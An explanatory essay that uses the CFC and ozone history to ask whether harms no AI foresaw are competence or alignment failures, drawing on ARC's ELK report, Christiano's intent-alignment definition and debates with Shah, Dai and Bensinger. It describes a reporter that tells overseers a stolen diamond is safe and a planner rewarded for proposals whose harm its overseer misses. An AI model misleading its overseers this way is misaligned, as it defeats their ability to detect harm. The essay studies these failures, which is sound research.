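# Are harms that no AI foresaw failures of competence or failures of alignment?

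## How an AI's plan is checked, and four ways a harm can be missed

An AI system can propose an action that people approve in good faith, and the action can then do harm that neither the system nor the people predicted. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people want, disagree about what went wrong in such cases. One view, found in the writing of the researcher Paul Christiano, is that the system did not know enough, which is a failure of competence that alignment research need not solve. Critics answer that whoever approves a powerful system's actions must also guard against consequences that no one predicted. The disagreement is only partly about words, because a system can miss a harm in several ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

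A chemical that reached the market long before AI illustrates the differences. In April 1930 the American engineer Thomas Midgley Jr. introduced dichlorodifluoromethane as a safe gas for household refrigerators, according to EBSCO's *Midgley Introduces Dichlorodifluoromethane as a Refrigerant Gas*. Midgley and Albert Henne, a chemist at General Motors, had made a range of fluorine compounds and tested each for boiling point, flammability, toxicity and other physical properties, according to the magazine Invention & Technology. General Motors and Du Pont formed a company to manufacture the gas, and production began that December, according to Salem Press. The gas is a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), a compound of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. According to *Stratospheric ozone depletion*, by the chemist F. Sherwood Rowland (2006), demand for CFCs grew 10% a year from 1950 to 1975, as manufacturers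 began using them in aerosol sprays, car air conditioners, cleaning solvents and plastic foams.

The inertness that made CFCs safe in a kitchen made them dangerous at an altitude of 30 kilometres. Rowland and a postdoctoral researcher, Mario Molina, worked this out in 1973 and 1974. They began with the ordinary ways in which the lower atmosphere gets rid of a gas and found that none applied: CFCs do not absorb the sunlight that reaches the ground, hardly dissolve in rain and do not react with the oxidising agents in the air. The molecules therefore drift about for a very long time (for Midgley's gas, Rowland and Molina estimated an average of 75 to 150 years) until they rise above most of the ozone layer, which shields the ground from the sun's most energetic ultraviolet radiation. Up there the radiation breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, and each chlorine atom enters a pair of reactions:

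Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together these turn one ozone molecule and one free oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Rowland and Molina projected 1972 emissions forward to the middle of the twenty-first century and predicted an eventual loss of 10% or more of stratospheric ozone. Ozone over Antarctica fell drastically each southern spring from the early 1980s. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and revised it in 1992 to ban further manufacture of CFCs.

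Now suppose that an AI had proposed the gas. A manufacturer asks for a coolant that boils at the right temperature, does not burn and does not poison anyone. The system searches through candidate compounds, forecasts what each would do in a household refrigerator and proposes dichlorodifluoromethane. The manufacturer's chemists study the forecast, find nothing wrong with it and approve the proposal. (Approval here means any decision to let a proposed action go ahead, whether people make it themselves or set up a process that makes it for them.) Half a century later, the gas is thinning the ozone layer. Whether this was a failure of competence or of alignment depends on what happened inside the system, so it helps to know its parts.

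### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an imaginary security system called the SmartVault. It is a building with a diamond inside, a camera on the diamond and a vast array of sensors and actuators for stopping burglars. The owners do not know how to work the actuators, so an AI operates them. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the system carries them out. Another part, the planner, searches over many sequences for one with a good forecast. People judge which forecast images are good, and another model learns to imitate their judgements so that the planner can apply them on a large scale.

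The people do not have to understand the actions, many of which are far too complicated to follow. This is attractive because the system can then use plans that its owners could never have devised. But a plan may protect only the picture of the diamond. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an account for general readers, gives the example of a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond to the camera lens. The people see a diamond and reward the result, and training then pushes the AI towards helping thieves who bring photographs. More cameras would make this harder, and Christiano and colleagues think extra sensors are sensible, but they do not want to rely on them because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might get past them all.

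Their own approach starts from the predictor. If it correctly forecasts that the screen will still show a diamond after the real one has gone, it must somehow have taken the tampering into account. The model therefore contains information about the tampering that the image doesn't show. So they add a third part, the reporter, which draws on the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained model to report the information it contains, including what its ordinary outputs don't show.

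Training a reporter is hard because people can supply reliable answers only for situations they understand, and two different reporters would do equally well on all of those. The good one, the direct translator, reports what the predictor represents as happening. The predictor might, for example, store what lies at each point in space, and the translator would convert this into "inside the vault", "in the robber's pack" or "out of the country". The bad one, the human simulator, answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. The two agree when the burglar is clumsy. When the tampering is too clever for people to detect, the direct translator reports a theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Christiano and colleagues considered a series of training methods that might favour the translator, and described a case in which each might fail.

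"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (ELK) counts a model's answer as a failure only if the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model knows it is wrong. According to the paper, a model is most likely to have this knowledge when it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event but denies that the event happened. The paper also compares any solution with the "unaligned benchmark", the AI that ordinary training would produce. A model that solves ELK does the same job about as well as the benchmark, with a similar amount of computation, and does not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another. The reporter does not have to know more than the predictor does.

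### Four states behind one wrong answer

In the refrigerant case, the chemists could ask the reporter directly whether the gas will thin the ozone layer. They could have asked this even in 1930 because, as Rowland recounts, Hartley had identified ozone in 1881 as the substance that removes short-wave ultraviolet from sunlight. Suppose the reporter answers no. At least four different states of the system would lead to that answer.

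The predictor may have forecast the ozone loss without the reporter passing it on. In the 1920s G. M. B. Dobson began regular measurements of ozone with an ultraviolet spectrometer. Suppose the predictor correctly forecasts a fall in such readings fifty years ahead, because it has modelled the chlorine's rise into the stratosphere, but the chemists look only at the forecasts about refrigerators. A reporter that then answers no is a human simulator, because it repeats what the chemists already believe. This is plainly the kind of case ELK is about, and it meets all the conditions that Christiano and colleagues set for a failure. A harm is unforeseen in the strict sense only if neither the AI nor its overseers had predicted it at the time of approval. This harm does not count, because part of the AI had predicted it.

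In a stranger case, only the planner's search reflects the ozone loss. For simplicity, Christiano and colleagues let the reader imagine a brute-force search, which tries one sequence after another and has learned nothing. A more practical planner would use learned rules to choose which sequences to examine closely. Suppose the manufacturer also sells sun cream, and its engineers trained the planner in simulated worlds and rewarded it for total profit. Long-lived chlorine compounds would tend to score well there, partly because thinner ozone sells more sun cream, and the planner could learn to favour them. The predictor, which models refrigerators, would contain nothing about ozone, so a reporter attached to it would find nothing. The planner would contain no forecast of ozone loss either, only a bias towards those compounds that ozone loss had helped produce.

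Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote on learned search that in practice they would care about ELK for each of the learned parts, but they leave these out because they do not believe the complication changes the basic picture. They are less confident in an appendix on a broader class, models that carry out optimisation of their own, where they say they have "very little idea how hard ELK will turn out to be". A leaning like the sun-cream one may not be knowledge at all, and perhaps no reporter could put it into words.

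A system can also miss a harm because it never draws a conclusion that follows from what it already represents. This is an unperformed inference. Scientists as a group were close to this position around 1973. James Lovelock had used a very sensitive detector to find one of the CFCs in every air sample from a 1971 voyage between England and Antarctica, in quantities that roughly matched everything industry had made. Laboratory studies had shown that the molecule absorbs short-wave ultraviolet, and other modellers had estimated how gases mix upwards through the atmosphere. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had identified a chain reaction in which chlorine might destroy ozone, but they were considering chlorine from volcanoes and Space Shuttle rockets, and they concluded that volcanoes would not be a significant source. Much of what Rowland and Molina did was to connect findings like these,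 and by Rowland's account neither of them had significant experience with atmospheric chemistry. An AI trained on the scientific literature of 1973 might have represented most of the same findings and gone on forecasting the performance of refrigerators, with no step in its computation that connected them.

When the gas went on sale in 1930, nobody knew the chemistry needed to predict that it would harm the ozone layer. Sydney Chapman published the first successful explanation of how sunlight makes and destroys ozone that year, and his reactions involved only oxygen. Nobody discovered the catalytic chains that destroy ozone until the second half of the century. In 1969 the atmospheric scientist Dütsch still presented 17 reactions among eight substances, all made of hydrogen and oxygen, as the only important ones in the stratosphere. An AI that knew what chemists knew in 1930 could have run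 every test Midgley and Henne ran, and reasoned flawlessly from the results, without coming close to discovering the chlorine chain.

There is no sharp line between lacking a premise and failing to draw an inference. A system that represents the basic laws of physics has, in some sense, the premises for calculating every reaction rate in the stratosphere, though the calculation might be far beyond its abilities. If deriving a consequence takes enough computation, it becomes misleading to say that the system "had" what it needed. The chlorine case doesn't show exactly how much computation is too much, but it does provide two dates that fall fairly clearly on opposite sides of the line.

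An honest reporter does not help in either situation. It can pass on only what the predictor has worked out, so it will say that the ozone layer is safe or, at best, that it has no information. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues accept that the direct translator in the SmartVault example answers wrongly when a trick deceives the predictor too.

### Intent, outcome and competence

Some of the disagreement over these cases comes from two uses of the word "alignment". Intent alignment, Christiano's sense, means that the AI is trying to do what its operator wants. Outcome alignment, the broader sense, means that the results of the AI's actions are what its operator wants. A competence failure is harm caused by the system's limited knowledge or ability, not by what it is trying to do.

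The 1930 case is easy to label with these definitions. An AI that was trying to find a harmless coolant but lacked the chemistry to see the danger had intent alignment but not outcome alignment, and the harm was a competence failure. Both sides can accept that description and still disagree about whether alignment researchers should work on the problem, and about what the chemists should have done before they said yes. The sun-cream planner is harder to label, because its search favours the compounds that do the harm even though no part of the system ever forecast it, and people can argue about whether favouring something in this way is a form of trying. The 1973 system is hard to label for a different reason, which is that it had every fact that mattered but missed a step of reasoning that somebody might have made it take before the approval.

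## The case that a harm nobody foresaw is a failure of competence

Christiano classifies such cases by what the system was trying to do. In April 2018 he wrote that an AI is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants, and he compared such an AI to a human assistant who is trying his hardest. The assistant can misunderstand an instruction, miss a bad side effect because he lacks some fact about the world, or see the side effect without realising that his employer would mind. He might even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano still counts him as aligned in all these cases, because the word describes his motives and not his knowledge or ability, so learning more would make him a better assistant without making him more aligned.

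Christiano makes the same point with an example of a smaller mistake. An AI buys apples for its operator because it believes he likes them, but he prefers oranges. The AI is trying to do what the operator wants, whatever that may be, and is only mistaken about what that is. Philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading of "trying to do what he wants". On the *de re* reading, the AI would have to be trying to do the specific thing the operator wants, which is to buy oranges, and it isn't. Christiano thinks a definition based on the *de re* reading would be defensible, but he prefers the *de dicto* one. The choice matters for unforeseen harm because, on the *de re* reading, an AI that releases an ozone-damaging gas when its operator wants the ozone layer intact could count as misaligned even if it had never heard of ozone.

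He chose the narrow definition because broader ones include many problems that he thought were much less urgent and would probably need totally different techniques. In a later discussion he partly withdrew this, saying he should not have written the sentence giving these reasons, because it is bad to use a definition to decide which research deserves priority. He still wanted to keep the problems apart so that people could try to solve them separately and compare how much each matters, but he did not think it was obvious that alignment should take priority over other aspects of safety.

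So a person can accept Christiano's classification and still think that competence failures deserve more work than alignment does. He called his reason for putting alignment first entirely quantitative, and his numbers were rough. He compared alignment with the danger that human values will gradually change for the worse, but not with blunders like the refrigerant. He put the chance of solidly superhuman AI within 20 "subjective years" at more than a third, and guessed that misalignment would then destroy about 20% of the value of the future, a loss of roughly 0.3% a year. He guessed that work on the change in values would be about ten times less cost-effective than work on alignment.

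Christiano also argued against defining alignment by its results. An AI that predicts the world better will tend to achieve better outcomes, so he asked whether such a definition would count improving an AI's predictions as alignment work. If it would, alignment research becomes hard to distinguish from ordinary capabilities research, and he considered such a definition a non-starter. He also thought it unreasonable to require that an aligned AI never pursue a harmful subgoal, because the AI would need perfect knowledge of the facts to comply. The 1930 refrigerant fits this argument well, since no change in anyone's motives would have supplied the missing knowledge of chemistry.

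The weak point of Christiano's definition, as he acknowledged, is the word "trying". Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but humans are not trying to maximise it. Similarly, nobody can infer an AI's motives from the objective its developers trained it on. Christiano's definition therefore doesn't make it any easier to classify the sun-cream planner, which favours ozone-destroying compounds without forecasting ozone loss.

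In a December 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Christiano gave the same definition and explained why motives worry him so much. He imagined a society in which machines do almost all the important thinking, as if there were ten bad employees for every human being. If the machines all want something different from what people want, people probably won't get their way. He also told Filan that there are many other risks in the early transition to AI, before AI systems are competent enough to help much with them, "so a lot of the work falls to us". He was more willing to leave later risks to the civilisation that comes after, which he expects AI systems largely to run. He said a nuclear war in that world might look to people today like a risk from AI, in the same sense that one could call nuclear war a risk of the industrial revolution.

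### Motivation and competence

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah read Christiano's 2018 definition as dividing the work into building an AI that is trying to do what people want (motivation) and making it able enough to succeed (competence). Researchers had often divided the work instead into defining the behaviour they want from an AI and then optimising for it.

Shah liked this split partly because people already seem to manage the motivation half. He could imagine a person sincerely trying to help him, but not one who could work out the optimal behaviour for his goals, let alone carry it out. He also thought small errors would do less damage. If people get a goal slightly wrong and a powerful system optimises for it, the result can be very bad. An AI with good motives and limited ability would certainly make mistakes, but he expected these to be mostly small and much less likely to cause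 something like human extinction. He allowed for exceptions, such as a well-meaning AI that builds an unaligned successor.

Shah's prediction goes further than Christiano's definition because it is a claim about how bad competence failures will be, and evidence could count against it. CFCs partly do, since their makers had good motives and ran careful tests, and the harm still reached the whole planet. But nobody had designed CFCs to escape notice, and governments agreed to restrict them 57 years after their introduction. The prediction is most plausible where people can still notice a mistake and reverse it. Critics such as Wei Dai object that the split classes some urgent problems as matters of competence, and people may then take them less seriously.

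### What the model must not know

The ELK report sets a different boundary for its problem, which is what the model knows. Christiano and colleagues point out that whether a camera shows what is really in the room is a question about the outside world, and that one can ask it without deciding what the AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying".

The formal statement of ELK (eliciting latent knowledge) defines the unaligned benchmark as a model architecture, a loss (a score for the model's errors, which training reduces) and a training algorithm. A proposed solution may change the architecture and the training, but the new model must have a similar loss when nobody asks it anything. An answer is acceptable as long as the model does not unambiguously "know" a better one, so a false answer passes if the model has no better one available.

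Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowing, but they list conditions that together would be strong evidence of it. The question must be about something definite in the world, with observable effects that people roughly understand. That thing must matter to the model's loss, so that if it had been different, the best output would have been different too. Some feature of the model's computation must also track it reliably, and this tracking must be part of why the model does well.

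Suppose the question is whether the ozone layer will thin. A predictor that foresees falling readings on Dobson's spectrometer has all these features. A predictor that forecasts only refrigerators does not, because its best forecast is the same whether or not the ozone layer survives. This is true of both the 1930 system and the 1973 system. The 1973 system contains most of the premises, but nothing in its computation varies with the future amount of ozone. The list therefore gives no reason to say that the system knew, and it groups an inference that a model never performed with plain ignorance. However, the list is not presented as a set of necessary conditions, so a model that fails it might still know in some sense that has not been specified.

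Even some things the model knows fall outside the problem. Christiano and colleagues want answers only to questions that people can already understand, and they accept that people may have no way to ask about some important events. In one of their examples, the AI understands viruses while its overseers believe that miasma causes flu, and it does not have to teach them about germs. Chemists in 1930 could ask about ozone, so a predictor that foresaw its loss would have to say so if asked, but it would not have to explain the chlorine chemistry.

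The comparison with an unaligned benchmark comes from a worry about competition. If the most effective AI systems search for plans that people cannot follow, somebody may have strong incentives to build them, and a safer system that is much slower or less capable may not displace them. That makes the benchmark a reasonable target for research, but it doesn't show that the benchmark's blunders are tolerable. If ordinary training in 1930 would have produced an AI that recommended CFCs, training with a perfect solution to ELK could have produced one that recommended them too.

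In places the report requires more than equality with the benchmark. In a passage on whether an AI can predict what people in the distant future will want, Christiano and colleagues do not expect it to do so in any detail. They think it mainly has to keep people safe and gain influence that it can use on their behalf later, and that if no AI can influence the far future, an aligned one loses nothing by failing as well. The AI must still be as smart as its unaligned rivals, answer honestly, and meet "a minimum bar of competence for reasoning about humans". That last requirement does not depend on what any other system can do, but it concerns predictions about people, and the report does not extend it to side effects in general.

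### Air that slowly drives people mad

The ARC researchers come closest to discussing an unforeseen harm in an appendix on how people might use honest answers to steer a powerful AI. In their proposal, a person compares versions of himself a day from now, rather than judging the far future, and picks the one he would rather hand his decisions to. That later self picks another, and so on through a long series of delegates, each of whom has learned a little more. The AI then chooses an action by predicting how much the last delegate would like it.

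Somebody could corrupt this series without any single step looking wrong. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement made by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain more paperclips. Five years after watching it, the viewer decides to devote his time to making paperclips. As a defence, they suggest considering all the advertisements he might have watched instead, which would have looked equally harmless to him beforehand. Nearly all the resulting versions of him think a world of paperclips would be pretty bad, and the procedure gives more weight to this average view than to the exception.

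Suppose that people are adapted to a certain kind of air. If the mixture or pressure changes slightly, they have no obvious problem, but they slowly go mad, too gradually for an outside observer to notice. An AI that imagines many possible atmospheres will find that people eventually go mad in most of them. Sanity in ordinary air then looks like the exception, and a rule that favours the average would treat madness as the proper result of careful thought.

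To deal with this, Christiano and colleagues want the AI or its overseer to reason directly about which changes of environment could cause trouble. It does not need to understand why different air would derange people. It could follow a rule of thumb, such as keeping people in the conditions they are adapted to where possible, and then look for the new conditions most like the old ones. Christiano and colleagues warn against favouring whatever would have happened by default, because other sophisticated AIs might have arranged the default to manipulate people.

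They say the AI must either be good enough at recognising changes that could derail people's thinking, or be able to act conservatively enough when it is uncertain, for example by isolating people from some changes or by agreeing with other AIs to make changes slowly. They expect fairly unsophisticated reasoning to be enough at first, provided that everyone moves slowly, because in this case no intelligent adversary is looking for a way round the precautions. They see this as a general challenge that humanity will face if faster technological change puts people into very new environments, and they "currently don't regard this as a problem with alignment per se".

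That is good evidence of how ARC classified such harms in 2021, but it does not settle what ARC would have said about a refrigerant. The example concerns damage to people's ability to think, which matters to this proposal because everything depends on the delegates' judgement. Applying it to every unforeseen side effect is a natural extension, but ARC did not make it. ARC still requires the AI to have skill or caution, and would find an AI with neither unacceptable whether it called the problem one of competence or alignment.

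Their rule of thumb is useful in the refrigerant case too. Nobody in 1930 could have listed chlorine chain reactions among the dangers, but manufacturers could have slowly increased production of an unfamiliar, unreactive gas while somebody measured where it went. Lovelock did not measure the gas until 1971, when demand was about seven times its 1950 level.

### Matching the planner's beliefs

Christiano's standard for an overseer is similarly comparative. Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives an early formal version, in which a strong agent B rewards a weaker agent A. A's reward for an action y is B(y), which is B's estimate of the action's true value to B, U(y). The estimate must be "efficient" relative to A, which means roughly that A cannot predict any error in it. If A expects B(y) to equal U(y) for every action, then A expects the action that earns the most reward to also be the most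 valuable to B.

This works even if B does not know the true value. To illustrate the condition, suppose a new refrigerant brings benefits worth 10, in arbitrary units, and will do 100 worth of damage to the ozone layer, so its true value is −90. An older refrigerant is worth 4, and everyone knows this. The planner proposes whichever gas it expects the overseer to score higher.

| Who foresees the ozone loss | Planner's estimate of the new gas | Overseer's score for it | Gas chosen | True value of the choice |
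|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the planner | −90 | 10 | New | −90 |
| Both | −90 | −90 | Old | 4 |
| Neither | 10 | 10 | New | −90 |

The condition fails only when the planner foresees the loss and the overseer does not. The planner is then rewarded for proposing something it expects to do harm, and it will find more such opportunities as it becomes more capable. When neither foresees the loss, the overseer has fully met the standard, even though the damage to the ozone layer is just as great.

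Arbital notes that the estimate can easily fail to be efficient even when B is smarter than A. For example, a chief chemist may know far more chemistry than his junior but not know what the junior saw in yesterday's test.

Christiano defended a version of this standard in December 2022, in a text discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. They discussed a simple design with a planning AI and a supervising AI. The supervising AI is an extra set of outputs on the same model, much like ARC's reporter. It sees all the data the planner sees, including the results of any experiments, and learns to answer questions about what plans would do. A human who consults it sets both the reward for the plans and the score for the answers.

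Alfour asked how anyone could trust the supervisor's judgement of plans unlike those it had learned from. Suppose that the supervisor can evaluate plans up to a day ahead, and that the planner then becomes able to plan years ahead and proposes something disastrous. Christiano replied that this left out the important step, which was how the planner had gained the new ability. Whatever the mechanism was, he expected to be able to explain how it could help the supervisor as well. He also said that no AI, aligned or not, would have practical experience of world-destroying plans, and that his worry was not whether his AI made well-calibrated forecasts about them. He was worried that an AI would use whatever abilities it had to disempower humanity deliberately. (Alfour had a further objection, about AI systems that do part of their thinking with outside tools.)

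Christiano did not expect the planner or the supervisor to predict the results of actions perfectly. His goal was for the supervisor's answers to be at least as correct as the planner's implicit beliefs. When Alfour suggested stopping the training if the supervisor predicted poorly, Christiano answered that nobody would ever have to stop because of prediction quality, which "should just be a capabilities issue". This is his most direct statement of the view, but he made it in a fast, informal exchange about when to stop training. It doesn't follow that he would let people carry out a particular plan based on poor predictions.

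His argument that the supervisor could meet the standard has a gap. He argued that training can always settle on a supervisor that reports the planner's implicit beliefs, so it will settle on something else only if that gets an even lower loss. But the human sets the loss, and a lower loss does not guarantee a truer answer. As Christiano and colleagues had written a year earlier, a human simulator copies any mistakes in people's labels, so it scores better than a direct translator whenever people make mistakes. Even without such mistakes, the two would score equally well, which is the unsolved part of ELK. Researchers would like the supervisor to match the planner's beliefs, but ordinary training may not achieve this.

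### Why leave better prediction to others?

Even if researchers did achieve it, there would still be harms that neither the planner nor the overseer foresaw. Defenders of the view have several arguments for leaving those harms to people outside alignment research.

Christiano expected that the problems his definition leaves out would need totally different techniques. The work on ELK supports this in the clear cases. A training method that favoured the direct translator would not have taught a chemist of 1930 about catalytic chains, but laboratory work on chlorine and ozone might have.

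The 1973 system is a less clear case. It might have made the missing connection if someone had told it to list everything that could eventually happen to a gas that nothing in the lower atmosphere removes, or if a second model had been trained to look for objections. Christiano and colleagues propose a similar AI critic for a different purpose, which is to point out how a human judgement might be wrong so that people put fewer confident mistakes into the training data. The same critic could question a plan before anyone approved it, which would be a form of oversight and would also improve the forecast. The two sets of techniques therefore overlap in the cases that are hardest to classify.

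A second argument is that better prediction will come anyway. Developers want accurate models because customers do, and training corrects many errors. Christiano told Alfour that if the supervisor were systematically overconfident or underconfident, training would adjust its confidence because that lowers the loss. But training corrects only the errors that the loss measures. It does not penalize a model that makes forecasts about refrigerators for ignoring the ozone layer, and a manufacturer has little commercial reason to pay for a forecast of harm to the public in fifty years.

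Christiano has similarly conceded that AI might speed up the changes that corrupt people's values more than it speeds up the understanding of how to prevent them. If AI systems turn out to be comparatively bad at philosophy and at thinking about long-term trajectories, he wrote, one of the most promising responses would be to improve their relative ability at those problems. Slow side effects seem to call for the same response. This would be work on competence, but the market might not provide it.

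Another argument is that no training method can make a reporter reveal information that the predictor doesn't contain. But the people who decide whether to go ahead have other sources of information. They can run an experiment, consult a differently trained model, start on a small scale or wait. A defender can reply that every action has some consequences nobody understands, so people can't refuse everything they don't fully understand. That is true, but they can still have a workable rule for approval, as long as it treats some kinds of ignorance as more serious than others.

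Finally, an AI that is trying to help has its own reasons to find things out. Christiano's aligned assistant decides whether to ask if someone prefers apples or oranges by weighing how much the choice matters, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying the question would be. Shah later compared this with assistance games, mathematical models in which an AI does not know what a person wants, assigns a probability to each possibility and learns more by interacting with the person. He also thought it would probably be easy to get a well-motivated AI to realise that it should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until people understand their own values better.

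Dai replied that an AI with very little idea of what people value can't tell which actions to ask about, because almost any action could be one it should ask about. Ignorance of facts causes a similar difficulty. An assistant who has never thought about the stratosphere won't ask about it. Christiano accepts that an aligned AI can misjudge when to ask. General caution is more useful here than specific questions, because a rule to keep people in familiar conditions works without a list of dangers.

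This argument depends on having an AI that is trying to help, and a solution to ELK would not by itself provide one. With an honest reporter in the SmartVault, people could reject plans that were bad according to the predictor, but nothing would make the planner search for effects that the predictor had left out. People would have to build that caution into their ratings. Christiano and colleagues sketch a way to do this, in which people favour futures that keep humans safe, preserve options and leave the larger choices to later generations. Under such ratings, a planner would tend to choose a coolant that people could stop using before it did lasting damage, provided that somebody thought to ask how long the gas would stay in the air and the predictor contained the answer.

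## The case that approval must guard against harms nobody worked out

Critics of this view start with the people who approve a plan. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), a conversation, contains an early and blunt version of their case. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that if a computer could calculate how various actions would change the world, its designers could have it report the results instead of acting on them. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, replied that even the calculation might be dangerous, since the program might turn the whole planet into computing hardware to find or test its answer. More generally, he said, people must be sure that anything they let a powerful AI do has no harmful side effects. He mentioned the number of species that humans have killed off as a side effect of doing other things.

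Nobody could ever be sure of that, so nobody could approve anything. A more defensible argument asks for less. Critics rarely set it out in full, but the steps are roughly these:

1. People approve an action in order to get an acceptable outcome.
2. A powerful action has more consequences than anyone works out beforehand.
3. A harm is just as bad if nobody knew about it.
4. Some harms are permanent, or last so long that noticing them later is little help.
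5. So people are not justified in approving a powerful action merely because they checked it for the harms they knew about.

CFCs illustrate the middle steps. No result of Midgley and Henne's tests could have shown what the gas would do in the stratosphere. The ozone loss was a surprise, but that didn't make it any smaller. CFCs last so long that much of what was in the air when production stopped will still be there decades later.

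The conclusion needs one more premise, about how likely and how bad the unknown harms are. Every choice has consequences that nobody works out, including the choice to refuse a plan, so without such a premise the argument would rule out everything. Take again the imaginary new refrigerant that brings benefits worth 10 and may do 100 worth of damage, and the older one that is worth 4. If q is the probability of the damage, the new gas is worth 10 − 100q on average, and it beats the old one only when

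10 − 100q > 4, or q < 0.06.

The critics are right that a chemist who has found no sign of harm shouldn't set q at zero, because his tests covered only some of the ways a gas can do harm. But he can't determine from the five steps whether q is 0.01 or 0.2, and his decision depends on it. The old refrigerant might have hidden harms too, although if people have used it for longer, they have had more time to notice them.

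A defender of the competence view can accept nearly all of this. In a 2018 exchange with Wei Dai, Christiano wrote that a perfectly safe AI would need a perfect understanding of physics and of every moral fact that might matter. Nobody will build one, so he thought that anyone who talks about "safe" or "aligned" AI must mean something milder, such as an AI that makes reasonable trade-offs between the risk of catastrophe and the downsides of doing nothing. He rejects the first step if it is offered as a description of what alignment research has to deliver. An acceptable outcome takes knowledge as well as good intentions, and his definition of alignment concerns only the intentions. He could therefore tell the chemists to be more careful and still deny that this was advice about alignment.

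To take their case further, critics have to make claims about alignment itself. They make three that are easy to confuse: that the word "alignment" ought to cover outcomes, that people neglect urgent problems once they have labelled them matters of competence, and that an AI with good intentions can still be catastrophically dangerous. A person could accept any one of these and reject the others.

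### Should the word cover outcomes?

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) defends the broad use of "alignment". By his account, MIRI worked with the computer scientist Stuart Russell to introduce "AI alignment" as a replacement for "Friendly AI", which made the problem sound as if it were only about giving an AI good values. MIRI wanted a neutral name for the whole technical problem of making powerful systems safe and pointing them at a goal, but Russell, and later Christiano, had a different meaning in mind. Christiano says he adopted the word in 2017 after an email discussion that Bensinger started. To Bensinger, an "aligned person" is someone who will behave in the right ways, and the parts of a machine are aligned when they are in the right places, whatever anybody intends.

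Bensinger has given up on getting everyone to agree, and now asks people to say "intent alignment" or "outcome alignment" when the difference matters. But he thinks if there were no word for outcome alignment, it would be very important to invent one. He wants researchers to keep thinking about the results they want, and he regards a precise technical concept as at best a loose proxy for those results.

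Another participant in that discussion thought it odd to call an AI aligned if it might want to murder everyone but couldn't get away with it. The narrow definition is odd in the opposite way, because an AI that destroys the ozone layer by accident can still count as aligned.

Christiano objected that if alignment means good long-term outcomes, then it includes studying high-energy physics, because that might keep an AI from causing a physical catastrophe by mistake. By the same reasoning, Dobson's ozone measurements would have been alignment research for an AI of the 1930s.

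Dai suggested a boundary that avoids this. He would include only problems that AI makes much worse and problems that AI did not cause but that some feature of an AI's design might best solve. An accident like the one with the refrigerant would then count if AI systems were inventing compounds much faster than anyone could test them, or if designers could get a planner to favour compounds that break down quickly. Basic research on chlorine would fall outside the boundary.

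Christiano and Dai nearly settled the matter. Christiano proposed calling the broad field "beneficial AI" and keeping "alignment" for the narrow one, and Dai said this seemed best to him on the merits, if only everyone would switch. The choice of words would not have changed what a careful chemist ought to do in 1930, but Dai warned that misunderstanding might lead to serious policy errors. When a researcher claims a method will achieve alignment, he said, many readers will assume it solves far more problems than the researcher has in mind. For example, a regulator who hears that a planner is "aligned" might allow its refrigerant onto the market without further tests.

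### Urgent problems on the competence side

Dai thought Shah's split would push aside urgent problems, most of which concerned what a well-meaning AI could do to people's values. It might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up. It might offer them something like today's video games and social media, but too powerful for parts of human motivation to resist. Or a user might ask for help with a moral question and get an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. The AI means no harm in any of these cases, and it may not foresee any. The people affected might never realise anything had gone wrong, since they would judge the result by their altered values.

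Dai thought that if solidly superhuman AI arrived within 20 subjective years, the risk of this kind of corruption was above 20% and comparable to the risk from badly motivated AI. He said he wasn't sure how to argue for this. Christiano asked for a positive argument and then sketched one himself, in which human values are very sensitive to new surroundings and AI changes those surroundings faster than anyone learns to protect the values. He put the probability of the part about AI at perhaps 50%. But the argument needs several things to be true at once, and he doubted that a lack of understanding was the main obstacle, because most people don't seem to care much about how their values change.

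Even so, the two men drew similar practical conclusions. Dai roughly counted 20 people working full-time on AI motivation and, as far as he knew, nobody working on the corruption of values. He argued that even a risk ten times smaller would deserve at least two researchers. Christiano replied that a ratio of about ten to one felt right. By that ratio, the field was neglecting the problem in 2018. This is decent evidence for Dai's claim of neglect, but it doesn't show that the label "competence" caused the neglect.

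Shah said he hadn't been thinking about such problems when he called motivation the urgent part. He classed them as strategy, and he expected that solving them would mostly require changing what people do with AI, for example by getting them to agree to be cautious. Dai asked why that wasn't equally an argument against hurrying to solve motivation, since people who can coordinate that well could also delay AI until somebody had solved it.

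Shah offered two reasons for treating the cases differently, though he didn't put much weight on either. One was that stopping AI development means interfering with something already under way, whereas nobody has yet settled how people will use advanced AI. He expected the public to be particularly wary of new things. The other was that people find it easier to accept rules that will bind them only later. Dai asked whether the same reasoning would have justified relying on people to stop AI development when it was new.

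The history of CFCs gives some support to each of them. Governments did agree to stop making the gases, but only after scientists had identified the harm, and the novelty of CFCs does not seem to have made buyers cautious. People cannot coordinate against a particular danger that nobody has thought of, but they can agree to introduce new things slowly.

Dai's claim is also strongest for the kind of harm he was discussing, damage to people's judgement about what matters. Toxicologists and atmospheric chemists study the physical side effects of new products whether or not anyone calls this alignment, but no comparable profession tests whether a new technology will damage that judgement.

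### Good intentions and bad beliefs

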